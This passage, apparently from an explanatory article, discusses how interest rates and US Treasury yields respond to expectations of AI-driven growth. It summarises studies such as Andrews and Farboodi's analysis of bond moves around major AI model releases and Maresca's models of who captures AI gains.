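Low interest rates are better evidence against investors being nearly certain of rapid AI-driven growth than against their seeing a substantial chance of it. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will jump to 10 percent after ten years and stay there, and otherwise expect 2 percent. A bond's price averages its value across both futures, and its payout is worth much less in the future where people are richer. In the formula above, the 30-year rate rises only from 3 to about 3.6 percent, and it would rise only to about 3.7 percent even if the bond were worthless in the AI future.

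The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings attractive new goods, for example, future money may be worth more to people than the formula implies. In support of the theory, Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates, though earlier studies of shorter-term rates found a weak or even negative relationship.

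Interest rates may also depend on who owns the AI, and two models by Caleb Maresca reach opposite results. In Maresca (2025), households compete to hold wealth before AI arrives, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent. In the later model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less.

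### How bond markets react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simple theory, impressive releases should raise yields, but yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

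Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but not around the other 13. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. For the 17 releases, the p-value was 0.007 over 15 trading days on either side, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For all 30 releases over the longer window of 30 days, it was 0.13, which is not statistically significant.

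One possible explanation is that investors became less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones. Both would be worthless if humanity went extinct, so a change in that risk alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did move for long-term bonds, so other beliefs must have changed too.

In the simplest version of their model, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. It is hard to believe that this effect lasts, because 30 such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points. At 0.1 points each, they would also have cut yields by 3 points, yet the Stanford tracker rated real interest rates as elevated in July 2026. Either the effects fade or other news offset them.

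The timing also makes the effect hard to isolate. Thirty windows of 31 trading days add up to 930 days, but the period contains only about 800, so many windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for this. The result keeps the same direction when they drop any three dates, but it sometimes loses statistical significance. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no consistent response, which is surprising if the releases changed investors' view of AI.

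Other explanations allow yields to fall while growth expectations rise. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of them in safe bonds. Or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes, faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That fits explanations based on who captures the profits, since open models should spread the gains more widely.

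Wachter and Wachter inferred a productivity boom from technology companies' spending, a more optimistic conclusion than a simple reading of bond yields suggests. Maresca's later model could reconcile the two. In that model, AI slightly lowers long-term yields while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent, so someone watching only government bonds would miss the change.
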